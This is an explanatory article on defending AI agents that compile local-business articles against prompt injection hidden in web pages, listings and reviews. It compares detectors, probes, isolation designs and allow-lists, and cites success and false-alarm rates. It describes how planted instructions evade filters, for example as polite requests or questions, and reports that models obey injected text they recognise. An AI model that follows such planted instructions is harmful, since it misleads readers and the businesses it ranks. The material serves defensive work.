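The test favoured the filter because the researchers had used all four ways of building a planted page during development, although the categories of instruction were new to it. A plumber who built his page in a different way might get past it more often. Even among the familiar kinds, 23% of "doorway" pages, which open with a summary written to match the query, got through under keyword search. Wording also mattered. When the researchers combined two search methods, one category of planted requests phrased as questions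 still reached the top ten half the time. A polite request to mention a firm may be similarly hard to catch.

The filter rejected between 0.59% and 0.65% of clean pages in the test, or about one in 160, which is slightly more than the target. Even with a low average, the filter can reject the same site again and again. An honest plumber's page may well repeat "emergency plumber" and the name of the town, which scientific abstracts don't do, so the error rate for local businesses could be much higher.

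### Cleaning pages and listings

Software that opens each page in an automated browser can check each element's size, position and colour, and discard text that a visitor wouldn't see. On Saxton's imitation council page, this would have removed three of the four instructions that reached his model, but not the fourth, which was in plain view. The browser takes longer than a simple text extractor, and a strict rule can also remove legitimate text, such as opening hours in a panel that opens only when clicked.

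The software can also record who wrote each passage. Labelling a sentence as part of a customer review may have little effect on the model, since Ye and colleagues found that wording largely overrode such labels. But a builder can also write rules in ordinary code, which apply however a passage is worded. A rule that keeps phone numbers in reviews out of an article's contact details would have blocked the fake airline numbers on Yelp. Another rule could prevent an owner's description from being counted as a customer's opinion. These rules take programming time and depend on accurate labels, which a listing copied from another directory may lack.

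Labels can also help an editor if the model has to cite the review behind each claim. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that someone then has to read and perhaps count those citations, because one good point may rest on a single review and another on dozens. The citations also may not explain why the model left out another product.

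An agent can take many facts in a listing as typed fields, which accept only values in a set form, instead of as prose. A phone number must have a valid length and contain only digits and permitted symbols, opening hours must be times, and a category must come from a fixed list. These checks keep instructions out of those fields, but they don't stop a fraudster from listing their own phone number. Names are harder to restrict because a firm can call itself almost anything. A length limit leaves less room for a command but may cut off a long genuine name.

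A web page has no such fields, so a model has to extract them. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main model lists the fields and types it wants before it sees the page. A separate worker model then reads the page and returns only a small data object. The software checks that this object is valid JSON, a standard data format, but doesn't enforce the list of fields. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still carry an instruction back to the main model. A builder who copies this design should therefore also have code check every value.

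### Marking text as untrusted

When a review or page has to reach the model as prose, the builder can mark the text as untrusted by surrounding it with special symbols or encoding it to set it apart. Wen and colleagues tested a version of this called spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded more often with the marking (35.2%) than without it (30.7%).

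A short safety notice added to every tool result did better in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models against difficult AgentDojo attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 34.6% to 0.1% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 18.2% for the older Qwen3-8B. For the smallest model, it rose slightly, from 7.7% to 8.5%. The share of harmless tasks that the models completed rose or fell by less than five percentage points.

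A reminder adds only a few words per page, so there's little reason to leave it out. But its effect ranges from almost complete protection to none, so a builder has to test it on the model the agent uses.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads outside text before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Builders often choose one by its published score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests whether fifteen detectors perform as well inside an agent as their published scores suggest.

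Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent tests without running a model, which produced tool results that were certain to be harmless. Detectors' false-alarm rates on these results ranged from zero to more than 90%. PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gave its highest possible score to a message saying only that a password had been updated. Its false alarms would have stopped 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

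Liu then adjusted each detector to a 1% false-alarm rate and measured the share of planted instructions it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming questions, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included more than 1,100 complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, trained on text that resembles what agents read, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 37.7% on BIPIA. In a third test, it caught every instruction Liu planted in product names like those a marketplace seller would write. This test is the closest to a business listing, but its instructions came from a published collection and nobody had reworded them to evade the detector.

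A detector seems to work best on text that looks like its training data, so a builder should measure false alarms on the listings, reviews and pages that the agent really collects. Even a low rate can cause trouble. If an agent checks ten web pages and 25 reviews separately, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, there's about a 30% chance that the detector blocks something harmless.

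In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on web pages with and without planted instructions. Most of the instructions came from live sites that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy and made a clean copy for comparison. The table gives results for some of the detectors. The shares caught are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

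| Detector | Instructions caught, HTML | False alarms, HTML | False alarms, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 6.5% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is the team's own detector and has only 0.8 billion parameters. The others are general models that the team prompted to detect injections. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught nearly every injection but also flagged two-thirds of the clean pages. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across ten clean HTML pages would be about 79% for GPT-6 Astra and about 13% for BrowseSafe-Guard.

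BrowseSafe-Guard's lead may be smaller on other pages, because its training and test pages came from the same collection. That collection may also lack subtle instructions, such as polite requests, because Chen and colleagues kept only pages that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious and that a majority of three models classified as containing an injection.

Converting pages to Markdown also raised BrowseSafe-Guard's false alarm rate from 1.4% to 7.4%, so a builder who changes the page format has to retest the detector. An agent still needs a separate detector even if its own model is good at detecting injected instructions, because some models in the study recognised an instruction when asked to look for it but still followed it while doing a task.

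Training a detector on a new attack can make it flag more legitimate content. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of attacks through pop-ups on web pages, retraining one detector on these attacks cut their success rate against two kinds of agent from about 90% to zero. But it also raised the detector's false-alarm rate on legitimate notices shown in place of the attacks, from 1.1% on both agents to 38.9% on one and 76.7% on the other.

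A builder also has to decide how much the software should discard when it detects a possible injection. If one suspicious review makes it drop the whole listing, a rival could remove a plumber from the article by posting a crude command as a review on his profile. Dropping only the review avoids this, though a false alarm may still remove a genuine review.

### Reading the model's internal activity

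The builder can also look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity. Dong and colleagues trained probes, like those in the study by Ye and colleagues, to detect from this activity whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. They used eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The main test used task areas, attacks and developer instructions that were not in the probes' training data.

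The probes had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with planted text than to a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. It doesn't give the error rate at any particular threshold, so a builder still has to choose a threshold and count the false alarms it produces.

Many of these models obeyed planted instructions even though a probe could detect them from the models' internal activity. In 31% of 634 steps where the probe had correctly detected planted text in Qwen3-8B, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the risk. In another 47%, the reasoning identified the risk, but the model still didn't respond safely.

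When the probe's score passed 0.5, the team's software began the model's reasoning with a warning, a few sentences long, about not carrying out tasks from outside text. This reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks the model completed fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. Giving the warning at every step also stopped every attack, but the model then completed only 82.4% of harmless tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the triggered warning reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9%.

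Builders who rent a closed model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can't normally read its internal activity. They may be able to run a small open model alongside it and probe that instead, because a probe on Qwen3-8B, tested on transcripts from other models, did about as well as those models' own probes. This adds the cost of running a second model. The probes were also trained mostly on instructions to take actions, such as sending an email, and might not detect a sentence that subtly praises one plumber.

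### Processing each review alone

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that today's language models can be made reliably safe for general use, so they restrict what a deceived model can affect. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" gives the example of an assistant that recommends products from customer reviews. If all the reviews go into one prompt, an instruction in a single review can change which product the model recommends. The paper's safer design, called map-reduce, uses a separate model call for each review. Each call returns a restricted output, and the software combines the outputs.

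For the plumbing article, suppose the agent has ten firms with five reviews each:

1. The builder chooses four questions: whether the plumber arrived on time, charged a fair price, fixed the problem, and answers emergency calls. The only permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "not mentioned".
2. The software makes 50 separate model calls. Each call receives one review and the questions, and has no access to tools.
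3. Ordinary code rejects any other answer and adds up the rest for each firm.
4. The model that writes the article receives the totals and never sees the reviews.

Suppose a review of plumber A contains an instruction to rank him first and leave out plumber B. Even if the instruction completely controls the model call that reads this review, the worst result is four "yes" answers. The software already has a record of which firm the review belongs to, so the call can't change B's totals, and the instruction to leave B out never reaches the model that writes the article.

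The planted review's false answers about A still count. If two of his four other reviews say he arrived on time, the planted review raises the share that say so from 50% to 60%. An ordinary fake review with no instruction would have the same effect. The design therefore limits a planted instruction to the effect of one false review, but it offers no protection against twenty fake reviews that agree.

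One review can change a firm's percentage by up to 20 points when there are five reviews, but by less than three points when there are 37. A builder who uses this design therefore has a good reason to collect more reviews than the official APIs usually provide, though each extra review needs another model call.

The article also loses detail, because four fixed questions would miss a customer's story about a plumber who came out on Christmas Day. The builder could ask a model to suggest better questions before it sees any reviews, or use a method that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for comparing job applicants. In that method, a model that has read none of the applications writes a sentence with blanks, and isolated model calls find the values to fill them. An article could then include the number of years each plumber has traded, although a planted claim could still inflate that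 number.

Their paper analyses designs and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence from AgentSys, a related design in which worker models read outside text. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, isolation alone cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.2%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 63.5% to 56.1%. The full system also checks risky actions and tries to remove instructions from suspicious text. It allowed 0.8% of attacks and completed 64.4% of harmless tasks, but used about four times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. When an automated attacker kept revising its text, the attack success rate rose to 2.1%.

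A stricter system in the same comparison, CaMeL, stopped every attack but completed only 30% of the harmless tasks. These tests measured whether an agent took a forbidden action, so a worker that returns a text field containing a flattering sentence about a plumber could pass and still slant the article.

### Checking the draft and limiting what the agent can do

Checking the draft against an independent source can expose a planted claim that every earlier defence missed. For the plumbing article, an editor or a program could compare each firm's name and phone number with a trade register. If the register has no phone number, someone may have to ring the firm. At two minutes a fact, checking three facts for each of ten plumbers takes an hour. An editor can also use the register to find local firms that the draft omits.

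Automatic filters on finished text are much cheaper. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) measured one that checks each response against a written policy. It took about 0.45 seconds and cost about $0.001 per response, so checking 1,000 articles of similar length would cost about a dollar. However, it can flag acceptable text. More importantly for the plumbers, a filter like this would miss a wrong phone number, because a wrong number breaks no content policy.

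A link allow-list is a list of sites that the article may link to. The software removes every other link, including a planted link to a payment page. A fixed list suits an article that cites a few government sites, but an article about local plumbers needs different links for each town. The builder would need to add addresses from the trade register or have an editor confirm them. The software will remove useful links if the list is incomplete, and an old list may contain a domain that has since changed owners. An allow-list also does not stop false statements in the text.

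A similar rule can reduce leaks by letting the agent open only addresses that the search engine returned. The model then can't send a secret to an attacker by putting it into a new web address. However, the rule also stops the agent from following useful links from one page to another.

Editorial approval can catch mistakes that no program detects, but it slows publication, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An editor who approves hundreds of drafts a day may only glance at each one. Showing the source beside each recommendation, phone number and link would help the editor focus on the claims that matter most.

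Restricting each agent's permissions limits the damage when all these checks fail. The agent that searches the web shouldn't have access to interview notes, contracts or the password for the publishing system. A second agent, with no web access, can combine the research with private notes, and separate software can publish the result only after an editor approves it. This separation means the publisher has to maintain more software, and the first agent can't use the notes to choose better searches.

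The separation has a gap if the first agent passes prose to the second, because that prose could contain a planted instruction to copy something from the notes into the article. Passing only typed fields narrows this gap, and an editor might still notice the private material before publication.

### What several defences achieve together

The five-step formula suggests that even imperfect defences can combine to reduce the risk. For example, if a planted instruction reaches the prompt 94% of the time, as in *SearchInject*, and the model then follows it 3.9% of the time, as Khodayari and colleagues measured on plain text, the model would follow about 3.7% of planted instructions. Cutting exposure to 16% would lower that to about 0.6%.

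This is an illustration and can't serve as a forecast, because the exposure rates come from planted pages in a collection of scientific abstracts, while the compliance rate comes from instructions, many of them crude, found on real websites. Nobody has measured both rates for the same planted pages in the same agent. *SearchInject* tested two models in a small follow-up but confirmed no successful attacks even without the filter, so the follow-up couldn't show whether the filter prevented any.

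The calculation also assumes that the instructions the filter misses are no more effective than the ones it blocks. This may be wrong, because a filter that removes blunt commands leaves behind polite requests and ordinary-looking questions, which a model may follow more often. If models followed 23% of the surviving instructions, the product would be back to about 3.7%, the same as without the filter. Adaptive attackers have also defeated many published defences.

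Defences that look for similar signs can miss the same attacks. A search filter and a detector that both look for commands may both miss a polite request, so adding the second could stop far fewer additional attacks than its own catch rate suggests. Checking facts against a trade register adds more protection, because rewording a false claim doesn't help it pass.
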